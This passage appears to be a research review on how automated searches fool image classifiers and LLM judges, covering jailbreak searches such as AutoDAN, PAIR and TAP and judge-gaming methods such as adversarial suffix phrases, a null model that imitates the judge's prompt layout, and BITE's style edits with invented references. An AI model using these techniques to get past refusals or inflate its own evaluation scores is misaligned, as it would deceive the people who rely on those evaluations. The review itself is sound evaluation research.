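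Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of the first half of this argument. Their theorem covers networks built from a common type of unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces. If you multiply an input by a larger and larger number α, you eventually stay on one piece, where each class score changes along a straight line. Suppose two classes score 2α and α. The confidence in the leading class is then

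1 / (1 + e^−α)

which is 73 per cent at α = 1 and 99.995 per cent at α = 10. In almost every direction, confidence approaches 100 per cent.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence within the permitted range. On smoothed random noise, average confidence ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across classifiers trained on four datasets. When they used the network's gradients to search near each noise image for the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.000 for all four. Adding plain noise to the training data corrected the overconfidence on plain noise, but for three of the four datasets, confidence on noise found by the search stayed at about 0.95 or above. Training on the highest-confidence noise images that a search could find lowered it to 0.16 or less.

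Another fix is to design the extra class mathematically instead of teaching it from examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that such a class can prevent arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes on inputs far from the training data.

Networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs, however. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets with inputs that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions generally moved towards the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that means cautiously spreading probability over the labels. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the network's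 constant terms determined the output. But digits deliberately altered to cause errors produced stronger signals than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the cautious guess. A search that selects for confidence finds exceptions to the usual drop in confidence.

The proposed remedy, a model of p(x), has had mixed results. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that standard networks were confident about unrecognisable images, but a classifier built from generative models of digits was not. With photographs, p(x) can be misleading. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Simpler images tended to get higher probabilities,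 which is a problem here because the pattern encoding favours simple, regular images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking whether an input's probability is typical of the training data instead of just high, and this caught several of the difficult cases.

### What does not carry over to text judges

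The image searches used a probability as the fitness score, so they selected directly for confidence. A search that raises a judge's grade does not select for confidence, so the claim that a text judge makes confident errors needs separate evidence.

A classifier without a class for fooling images must divide its probability among the labels it has, even when the picture is random noise. A judge that scores one answer at a time can give gibberish a 1 out of 10, so it is harder to get a high score with nonsense. A pairwise judge is more like the classifier when it has to choose between two bad answers.

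The theorem about ReLU networks depends on multiplying an input by ever larger numbers, which can't be done with a sentence. A search can only change text by whole tokens, and whole-number grades can hide small gains. The results are also harder to check, because it may take an expert to see that a fluent proof is wrong, while anyone can see that an image of static is not a robin.

The choice of encoding still matters for text, because a search that gets its mutations from a language model may never test how the judge responds to text that looks like random noise.

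## What do genetic jailbreak searches such as AutoDAN show about judges?

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a genetic search for jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot past its refusals. Researchers run such searches to test how well developers have trained a model to refuse harmful requests. AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt. A language model rewrites it many times, and the rewrites form the first population.

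A prompt's fitness is the log of the probability that the model under attack, known as the target, begins its reply with a given phrase that signals agreement. Calculating this requires the target's token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues ran the search on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

AutoDAN copies its highest-scoring prompts unchanged into the next generation (elitism) and picks parents for the remaining places with probability proportional to e^fitness. Fitness is the log probability of the agreeable opening, so e^fitness is the probability itself. A prompt that gives the opening a probability of 0.02 is therefore twice as likely to become a parent as one that gives it 0.01.

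The search recombines prompts at two levels. At the paragraph level, two parents swap sentences, and a language model occasionally rewrites a child. At the sentence level, the program scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. Words that mostly occur in good prompts spread, including some that were there only by luck. The search stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", or when it runs out of rounds.

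AutoDAN builds all its candidates from readable text, and the prompts it selects stay fairly readable. Liu and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. AutoDAN's prompts against the model Vicuna had a perplexity of 46, compared with 23 for the handwritten prompt and 1,532 for GCG's prompts. GCG uses the target's gradients to choose individual tokens and often produces gibberish.

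AutoDAN selects prompts by how likely the target model is to comply with them, without using an LLM judge. The prompts it finds are therefore evidence about the target's training.

### Target errors and judge errors

Suppose a shop tells its chatbot not to reveal a discount code, and a search looks for prompts that extract it. One prompt produces the real code, and another produces "Certainly, the code is SAVE-99", which the chatbot made up. A judge reading the replies may well count both as successes.

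A judge that reported a leak for both prompts would be right about the real code, which the chatbot leaked, but wrong about the invented one. Trying the invented code at the checkout would expose this error without relying on the judge. In general, a jailbreak search fools a judge only if the judge reports a harmful answer where there is none.

Judges can also make the opposite error by missing a harmful answer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that minor changes to an output that didn't affect its safety raised a judge's miss rate by up to 0.24. Misses lower a jailbreak search's measured success rate, so they can't explain an inflated one.

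### Searches that use a judge's score

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a search in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker uses the conversation so far, including the verdict, to write a new prompt. The search ends when the judge first finds a jailbreak. PAIR runs several of these conversations in parallel, but never compares their prompts or discards the weaker ones.

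TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), adds that selection step. The attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt. A judge removes those that have strayed from the original request, scores the target's replies to the rest from 1 to 10, and keeps only the top-scoring prompts for the next round. TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 84 per cent, but only 48 per cent when the attacker wrote one variation at a time.

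Later searches have kept this design. *InfoFlood* (2025) rewrites a request until a GPT-4 judge gives the reply the maximum score or the attempts run out, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds directly on TAP.

Stopping at the first positive verdict gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. Llama Guard, a small model trained to detect unsafe content, wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the harmless replies, GPT-4 flagged 16 per cent, and a check for refusal phrases flagged 23 per cent. They chose Llama Guard for their experiments. PAIR made up to 90 attempts per request. If each harmless reply had an independent 7 per cent chance of a false alarm, the search would report a success against a target that never gave in with probability

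1 − 0.93^90 ≈ 99.9 per cent

PAIR reported no successes against Claude 2 on 100 requests, which means Llama Guard classified about 9,000 replies without a false alarm. Plain refusals are evidently easy to recognise, so the risk of false alarms comes from replies that engage with the request without answering it.

A weaker judge can end the search within a few queries by wrongly classifying a response as a jailbreak. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, searches against GPT-4 Turbo stopped after an average of 4.4 queries instead of 22.5. GPT-4, which graded the final results, found a jailbreak for only 4 per cent of the requests. A check for refusal phrases did equally badly. GPT-4 rather than a person identified these errors, and they occurred too early for selection over many rounds to have contributed much.

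### From a keyword check to a human reader

Liu and colleagues measured AutoDAN's success in two ways. Their keyword check counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Their recheck asks GPT-4 whether the reply essentially answers the request. They compared these measures with human labels only on a small sample of GCG's replies, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues had people label TAP's results. The table shows how the success rates change, in per cent:

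| Search and target | Keyword check | GPT-4 | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN on Vicuna | 97.7 | 91.7 | – |
| AutoDAN on Guanaco | 98.5 | 93.7 | – |
| AutoDAN on Llama 2 | 60.8 | 65.6 | – |
| GCG on Llama 2 (50 replies) | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| TAP on Vicuna | – | 98 | 84 |
| TAP on GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 76 | 80 |
| TAP on GPT-4 | – | 90 | 74 |
| TAP on GPT-4 Turbo | – | 84 | 76 |
| TAP on GPT-4o | – | 94 | 88 |

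The recheck lowers AutoDAN's success rate on two targets and raises it on the third because the keyword check wrongly counts off-topic rambling as a success and an answer followed by "but this is illegal" as a refusal.

Two judging methods can count the same number of successes but differ on which replies succeeded. On the 50 GCG replies, the keyword check and the majority of five human readers each counted seven successes, but their verdicts differed on 12 replies, so they had only one success in common. The GPT-4 check counted 12 successes and differed from the readers on five replies, so it must have included all seven of theirs and five false ones. Some of those five may not be GPT-4's own verdicts, because Liu and colleagues also counted a reply as a success if it triggered the provider's content filter. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the success rate on the same replies was 74 per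 cent.

The human labels for TAP are more informative about search, because GPT-4 both steered the search and graded the results. Labellers who did not know which method had produced each reply found success rates 6 to 16 points lower than GPT-4 did on four of the five targets, and 4 points higher on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the successes GPT-4 counted were therefore judge errors, but most were real failures of the target.

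### How do judges perform on attacked outputs?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a much larger test with human labels. It covers five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. The attacks were repeated direct requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score as its reward, PAIR, and a form of best-of-n sampling that makes small random changes to the request. The StrongREJECT judge flagged the replies it rated harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

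The labellers judged 1,437 replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22 per cent of them. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its report that higher ratings were rarer fits the counts. The labellers considered only whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate, so they would have marked the invented discount code as harmful. Under a standard that required accurate content, even more of StrongREJECT's ratings would count as false alarms.

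The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half were harmful, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. On replies to direct requests, one judge got 45 per cent right when the target was Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent when it was Gemma 27B. Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. The probability that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

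These results are far worse than those on ordinary test sets. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 96 of 100 replies. The three annotators almost always agreed, which suggests that most of the replies were clear-cut. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded most plain refusals. If a judge gets 900 plain refusals right and half of 100 difficult replies wrong, its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent. The coin-flip result therefore applies to this harder sample, not to judges in general. A search that stops on a positive verdict also ends on a flagged reply, so the harder sample is closer to what a search returns.

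The false alarms affected best-of-n sampling most. It made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and in the paper's main example it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared. The researchers corrected each rate with

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

where precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. After this correction, best-of-n had the lowest rate. With an invented reported rate of 90 per cent and a precision of 0.2, for example, the corrected rate would be 18 per cent.

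The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. If each of ten replies independently has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. The extra replies help much less if they all share the same mistake.

Best-of-n draws each attempt independently, so selection over generations can't explain its false alarms. For the attacks that improve a prompt step by step, human-rated harm stayed roughly flat as the optimisation went on, and the judges' scores did not consistently rise. One of those attacks selected for a judge's score, so this is some evidence that more rounds don't steadily produce more wrong high scores.

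*SARSteer* (2025) compares human labels with 500 of a judge's verdicts on replies from models that take spoken input. The judge labeled 43 harmless replies as harmful and missed three harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the subject, for example by explaining the danger or how to prevent it, so the topic apparently triggered the false alarms.

### Second opinions from several judges

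Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had a panel recheck the successes that jailbreak searches reported against three models from the developer Anthropic. Five judges from different developers read each reply, and at least four had to call it harmful. The share of reported successes that the panel confirmed, in per cent, was:

| Target | PAIR | TAP | One-shot persuasion |
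|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 15.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Fable 5 | 29.6 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Fable 5.1 | not run | 93.8 | 71.8 |

One-shot persuasion is a useful comparison because it rewords a request once and uses no feedback. On Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, TAP's successes held up about as well as those of one-shot persuasion, which gives no sign that selecting on a judge's score produced extra false successes. PAIR's successes held up much worse. PAIR allowed more attempts per request than TAP, and each extra attempt was another chance for a false success, but PAIR also ran on only some of the requests.

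A jailbreak that the panel rejects may still be real. One judge called only 20 per cent of the replies harmful, while the other four ranged from 58 to 67 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the voting rule. For TAP and persuasion on Opus 4.8, 10.4 per cent of attempts count as jailbreaks if one vote is enough, and 1.4 per cent if all five judges must agree. Franco reports no large human audit, but he read some of the unanimous cases in full and found that about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the request asked for. These replies begin like the false alarms in *SARSteer*, so a reader has to get to the end to tell them apart.

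Agreement among judges doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. On several requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

Judges can also differ more often in their exact scores than in whether they count a reply as a jailbreak. *ADVERSA*, a small 2026 pilot by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, covered 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the judges, and all three scored every reply from 1 to 5. Any two judges gave the same score only 41 to 60 per cent of the time, but most disagreements were between a hard refusal (1) and a soft refusal (2), neither of which counts as a jailbreak. All three judges scored each of the four reported jailbreaks at 4 or above, though the pilot had no human labels to check those scores against.

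The pilot also found that attackers can lose their way in longer searches, which Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues call attacker drift. In preliminary runs of 30 rounds, the attacker model gradually stopped pursuing its objective, and by rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights. They had trained it on single exchanges, and the growing record of polite replies drew it towards the same tone. Chao and colleagues saw a related problem in PAIR, where the attacker got stuck repeating itself in very long conversations. An attacker that reads the whole conversation keeps its failed attempts in its prompt, whereas a genetic algorithm discards them, so more rounds don't necessarily mean more selection. All four jailbreaks in the pilot came in the first two rounds.

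### How much of the evidence concerns the judge?

AutoDAN's search provides evidence only about the target, since a judge is used only afterwards, to grade the results. Successes from PAIR and TAP reflect both the target and the judge, in proportions that vary widely. Across the five TAP targets in the table above, human readers found an average success rate of 80.4 per cent and GPT-4 found 88.4 per cent, so the human count was about nine-tenths of the judge's. Franco's panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 reported successes, or 47 per cent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed 22 per cent of the flagged replies they labelled.

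Averaging these figures would make little sense because the attacks, targets and definitions of harm differ. They show that safety judges sometimes label harmless responses as harmful, and that a search can stop on such an error. They are weak evidence that selection over generations creates the errors, because the worst-affected attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sampled independently and the weak judges in TAP failed within about five queries. None of these studies measured how confident the judges were when they were wrong.

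## How far can iterative search raise an LLM judge's score?

Jailbreak searches test judges only incidentally, because they are designed to get a reply out of the target. Three other studies searched directly for text that raises a judge's score, and all three found some. In one, a reply that answered nothing beat a GPT-4 model's answers most of the time. The studies differ in how much of the rise came from the search and in how well they show that the text didn't deserve the higher score.

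### Four words at the end of a summary

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. They used two collections of machine-written text that people had already rated. One had 16 summaries for each of 100 passages, and the other had six possible replies for each of 60 conversations. The judges scored each text from 1 to 5.

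The search builds a four-word phrase one word at a time. It tries each word on an English word list at the end of a few dozen training texts, keeps the one that gives the highest average score, and then looks for the next word to follow it. The search is greedy, so it never changes an earlier word. It also has to add a word in every round, even if every available word lowers the score.

An outsider may not be able to query the real judge that many times. Raina and colleagues therefore searched on a substitute, the small open model FlanT5-xl, and then tried the finished phrases on three larger judges. These are the average scores for overall quality on passages and conversations that the search had not used:

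| Judge | Summaries, before | Summaries, with phrase | Replies, before | Replies, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (searched) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

On FlanT5, the phrase moved a typical summary from the middle of the 16 to first place almost every time. The gains grew with each added word. For the conversation replies, the average score rose from 2.93 without the phrase to 3.61 with one word, 4.12 with two, 4.42 with three and 4.63 with four.

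Nobody rated the texts again with the phrase attached, but it is hard to see how it could have improved them. The added phrases were strings of obscure words, mostly terms of praise, unrelated to the passage. Nearly all of the gain therefore counts as fooling the judge. But FlanT5 was already a weak judge. Its overall scores for summaries had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

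The paper's abstract describes drastic score inflation on judges that were not used in the search. The table supports that for Llama 2, but Mistral's scores hardly changed and GPT-3.5's fell on both tasks. Phrase length was part of the problem. The first three words of the phrase for replies raised GPT-3.5's average from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases start to fit peculiarities of the substitute judge. The result also depended on what the judge was asked to score. Mistral's overall score for replies barely changed, but when a different phrase targeted continuity (how well a reply follows from the conversation), its continuity score rose from 2.01 to 3.27.

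A modest rise in score can still decide a ranking. Llama 2, as the judge, gave the altered replies a mediocre average of 3.09, but they ranked first of six nearly every time because it gave all the original replies about 2.3.

The same search failed against UniEval, an evaluator fine-tuned to rate summaries. UniEval's overall score, which is on a different scale, fell from 0.80 to 0.73 with the four words attached. Only its fluency score rose, from 0.74 to 0.77.

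### Why did pairwise judging resist?

Raina and colleagues also ran the search against FlanT5 as a pairwise judge. On average, an unaltered text beats another from the same set half the time. With the four-word phrases, the average probability of winning rose to between 51.3 and 57.1 per cent, depending on the task and the quality being judged.

One possible reason is that the judge sees every pair in both orders. The probability that a text wins is

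½ × [P(judge picks the first text, when the altered text is first) + P(judge picks the second text, when the altered text is second)]

If a phrase makes the judge pick the first text with probability 0.9 regardless of which text contains the phrase, the altered text's win probability, averaged over both orders, is ½ × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5, so the phrase gives it no advantage. To help, the phrase would have to push the judge toward the first text when the altered text comes first and toward the second when it comes second.

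To test this explanation, Raina and colleagues kept the altered text in one position and ran the search again. With the altered text always first, its probability of winning rose from 41.5 to 50.0 per cent with one word, but was only 47.1 per cent with three. With the altered text always second, it rose from 58.5 to 62.6 per cent with four words. These gains are not much larger than before, so the two orders explain little of the resistance. The search could read FlanT5's probabilities in both formats, so a coarser signal does not explain it either. The phrase may have to outweigh the text it is compared with, but the paper does not establish the cause.

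This was only one judge and one kind of edit. A different search later did very well against pairwise judges.

### A reply that answers nothing

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, in three public benchmarks. On one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, which is also a version of GPT-4. A fixed text that contains no information can't deserve to win, so the experiment doesn't need human raters to establish its quality.

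Zheng and colleagues first tried replies that praised themselves or asked for a high rating, but the judge gave these win rates below 1 per cent. They then wrote a reply by hand that imitated the layout of the judge's own form. This reply had a win rate of 76.8 per cent after the benchmark's correction for length. The judge receives the instruction, both answers and its own task in one long text, and the imitation made it misidentify which parts belonged to the submitted reply.

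Zheng and colleagues then added a string of tokens to the structured reply and improved it by hill climbing. Each step replaces one randomly chosen token with another random token. The program keeps the change if the judge's probability of choosing the null model, combined over ten training instructions, does not fall. After 384 steps, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5 per cent. The training instructions came from a different public dataset, so the search had never used the 805 test instructions, and the win rate is not inflated by reporting the luckiest score.

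For the GPT-4 judge, then, the search added 9.7 points to what the handwritten structure had already achieved. With weaker open judges, the balance was completely different. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent and corrected for length:

| Judge | Structure alone | Structure and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.4 | 95.1 |
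| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 99.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.1 | 95.3 |

On the open judges, the structure had almost no effect without the search. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models are worse at following instructions, and so less likely to follow fake ones. The searches against the two Llama judges ran for 8,192 steps, about 21 times as many as the search against GPT-4, so the last column doesn't show which judge is easiest to fool in the same number of steps.

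Against GPT-4, the search could not have succeeded without the structure. Zheng and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, one of them from Raina and colleagues, that search for words or tokens without imitating the form. Both had a win rate of 0.0 per cent, while simpler versions of the structure had win rates of 16.9 and 38.8 per cent. The paper does not report a search without structure against the open judges, where the search produced most of the gain.

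The hill climber could improve from a win rate of 0.4 per cent probably because it used the judge's probabilities. At that win rate, nearly every small change would still leave it losing, so a search that used only the verdicts would have little to guide it. But if a change raises the null model's chance of being chosen from 0.001 to 0.01, the natural logarithm of the probability rises by 2.3 and the program keeps the change. Using the probability as the fitness also means that this search, like the ones on image classifiers, selected for confidence, although the win rate of 86.5 per cent does not measure that confidence.

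Almost 10 points of the headline figure come from AlpacaEval 2.0's adjustment for length. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the adjustment is meant to stop people from gaming the benchmark with them. It helps the null model because its reply is short. Without the adjustment, the null model's win rate was 76.9 per cent with the search and 59.5 per cent without the search.

Results on the other two benchmarks were similar. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which is also pairwise, the search raised the null model's win rate from 67.2 to 83.0 per cent, compared with 82.6 per cent for the best verified real model at the time. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores one answer at a time out of 10, the search raised the score from 7.75 to 9.55, compared with 8.96 for the best verified real model. The best verified real model on AlpacaEval 2.0 scored 57.5 per cent.

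The null model's success did not carry over to a different judge. When Zheng and colleagues tested the replies built for GPT-4 on GPT-3.5, the structured reply had a win rate of 13.5 per cent and the version improved by search had 0.4 per cent. The tokens added by search raised the win rate on one judge and lowered it on the other, much as the fourth word did in Raina and colleagues' experiments.

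### Choosing among eight edits

Anyone who read the null model's reply would reject it at once. With their method BITE, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yang and colleagues instead started from real answers and tried to raise their scores by changing the style.

BITE chooses from eight edits. It can make the tone more cheerful, pad the answer with redundant sentences, insert an irrelevant aside, add an emoji, add formatting such as bold type, turn the answer into structured data, add a made-up book reference, or claim that earlier evaluators liked the answer. A small language model carries out the edit.

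The program keeps a pool of up to three answers, starting with only the original. In each of 25 rounds, it picks an answer from the pool at random, edits it, and has the judge score the result. The new answer joins the pool, and if the pool then has four answers, the lowest-scoring one is dropped. Edits can therefore accumulate over several rounds, but the program never combines two answers, as a genetic algorithm with crossover would.

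To choose the edit, BITE uses a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler's problem of deciding which slot machine to play next. It gives each edit a priority:

priority = predicted gain + α × uncertainty of the prediction

A simple linear model, fitted to the results so far, predicts each edit's gain from the question and the current answer. α sets how strongly BITE favours edits whose gains are uncertain. Suppose padding has a predicted gain of 0.4 points and, after many tries, an uncertainty term of 0.1. Adding an emoji has a predicted gain of 0.3 and, after a single try, an uncertainty term of 0.3. The two terms sum to a priority of 0.6 for the emoji and 0.5 for padding, so BITE tries another emoji. With more tries, the uncertainty shrinks and BITE settles on the edits that work.

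Yang and colleagues tested BITE on questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto with five judges. They compared it with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, which they turned from jailbreaking to raising scores, and with several ways of injecting instructions to the judge in a single attempt. The average gains were:

| Method | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
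| BITE | 2.01 | 1.91 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| PAIR | 1.28 | 1.86 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| AutoDAN | 0.94 | 1.37 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| TAP | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Simplest one-shot injection | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

These averages seem to mix scores from 1 to 9 with pairwise verdicts on much narrower scales, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring gains in points out of nine. On the 9-point scale alone, average scores rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard.

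BITE came first with every judge, although PAIR was very close on DeepSeek-R1. TAP did worse than the simplest injection on all five judges, even though it had 25 attempts and the injection had one, so iteration is evidently not enough if the search varies the wrong things.

AutoDAN's lower gains are poor evidence against genetic search because Yang and colleagues gave every iterative method 25 interactions with the judge. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 would need 100 interactions just to score its first generation.

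The number of steps also mattered in a comparison with JudgeDeceiver, a search that uses the judge's gradients. Against a small Qwen judge, JudgeDeceiver gained nothing in 25 steps, 0.89 points in 100 and 2.00 in 600, while BITE gained 1.91 in 25. JudgeDeceiver failed against a small DeepSeek model that reasons before it gives a verdict, while BITE gained 2.00 points. Yang and colleagues explain that JudgeDeceiver is designed to control the first words of the judge's response, which in a reasoning model are not the verdict.

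### Did the bandit matter?

Yang and colleagues ran three simpler methods alongside BITE. One rewrites the answer once to make it clearer. Another repeats that rewriting for 25 rounds with the same pool. The third keeps the pool and the eight edits but picks the edits at random. These are the gains in points on the 9-point scale:

| Questions | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
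|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, objective | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, subjective | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| Arena-Hard, objective | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, subjective | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 |

Random edits achieved 96 to 98 per cent of BITE's gain in these tests and 87 to 92 per cent in the pairwise tests. In a direct comparison of the final answers, BITE's beat or tied the random method's 91 per cent of the time, but the average difference in score was only 0.105. The bandit helps a little, but nearly all of the gain comes from the eight edits and from keeping the best results.

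Like BITE, the random method keeps a pool of winning answers and adds new edits to them, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of accumulating edits over generations. A control for that would make 25 separate edits to the original answer and keep the best result.

The control matters more in the peer-review test, where BITE tried to raise scores on a benchmark of AI-generated research papers:

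| Judge | Start | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

The score rose nearly two points, from 5.67 to 7.63, but rewriting for clarity alone accounts for 1.17 of them. How easily a judge's score can be raised may also depend on the task. Qwen3 had the largest gain of any judge on the chatbot questions but gained only half a point here, from 6.01 to 6.50.

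It is also unclear what BITE edited in this test. The main text describes an author raising a submission's score, but according to an appendix, BITE restyled a competent review of each paper. If the appendix is right, the test shows that judges prefer restyled reviews, which is poor evidence that authors could get papers accepted by restyling them.

### Were the edited answers really no better?

The null model's reply is a fooling input by design, and a summary with four stray words at the end is nearly one too. BITE's answers are harder to classify because some style changes, such as adding headings and bold type, can make a long answer easier to use, and a judge may be right to reward them.

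Yang and colleagues used models to check that the edits preserved the meaning. GPT-5 rated how well each kind of edit did this, on a scale from −1 to 1. Padding and structured data got 1.00, the cheerful tone 0.89 and the made-up reference 0.72. A small embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its content, measured the similarity between the original and final answers. Such a model can easily miss one altered word. The paper reports no human ratings of whether the edited answers were better, worse or equal.

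Two of the eight edits add false information rather than change the style. One invents a book reference, and the other invents a report of what earlier evaluators thought. An honest grader who noticed either would lower the score, so if such an edit raised it, the judge was clearly wrong and BITE had found an input that fooled it. But the published gains combine all eight edits, so we can't tell how much of the two points came from the dishonest ones and how much from formatting.

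If the judges rewarded only clarity, the control of repeated rewriting for clarity should have done as well as the style edits. It gained 0.5 to 0.9 points less than random edits on the 9-point scale, which suggests that the judges also reward something else. The exception is the pairwise test on Arena-Hard's objective questions, where rewriting gained 1.33 points and random edits gained 1.30.

In a regression across all the edited answers, all five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. The instruction for padding was to add redundant sentences and no new facts, so a preference for length is a plausible source of unearned points. The regression can't prove this, because the longer answers also differed in other ways.

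The net gain metric in Li and colleagues' RobustJudge framework would measure how much of the score increase is unearned. BITE raised AlpacaEval scores from 6.35 to 8.55 on average, a gain of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. If blind readers found the edited answers better by 0.1 (an invented figure), the net gain would be 0.175, or 1.4 of the original 2.2 points. The objective questions would have been a good place to measure this, because their final answers could have been checked against known solutions. Yang and colleagues point out that BITE raised scores there too, and take this as proof that style biases judgements of factual correctness. The evidence would be stronger if they had shown that the edited answers were no more correct than the originals.

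### Scores that nobody checked twice

BITE's main results use the best score the judge gave in 25 rounds, so the winner's curse may have inflated them. Yang and colleagues do not report how much their judges' scores vary, or describe rescoring the winners with the same judge.

The low starting scores may add to the problem. The original AlpacaEval answers averaged 6.35 with a standard deviation of 2.7, so many started far below the average. Some of those scores were probably low by chance and would have risen if the judge had scored the unedited answers again. A single rewrite, before any selection, raised the score by at least one point for 55 to 70 per cent of the answers, depending on the benchmark and question type.

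Luck can't easily explain the whole result, because the controls benefit from it too. Repeated rewriting is also scored by its best result over 25 rounds, and it still did worse than the style edits in most tests. Part of that difference could arise if the style edits produced more varied answers, since a wider spread of scores raises the highest of the 25. But the difference is fairly large, and it appears with four of the five judges in the peer-review test. With the fifth, o3-mini, random edits and rewriting tied.

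In another test, a language model stripped the style from both the original and the edited answers before the judge scored them. The score gap between them shrank from 2.41 points to 0.06 on Arena-Hard and from 2.20 to 0.38 on AlpacaEval. This makes it unlikely that the edits had improved the substance of the answers, because extra substance should have survived the stripping. But the test doesn't separate the effect of style from luck, because the judge scored the stripped answers anew, and a lucky score would have fallen the second time anyway.

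The same difficulty affects the transfer results. Yang and colleagues tested answers that had succeeded against one judge on the others, and the success rates were mostly low. They attribute this to each judge having its own weaknesses. The regression partly supports this, since Gemini and Qwen3 gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. But all five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to italics, so an answer that succeeded by being longer should have done well with all of them.

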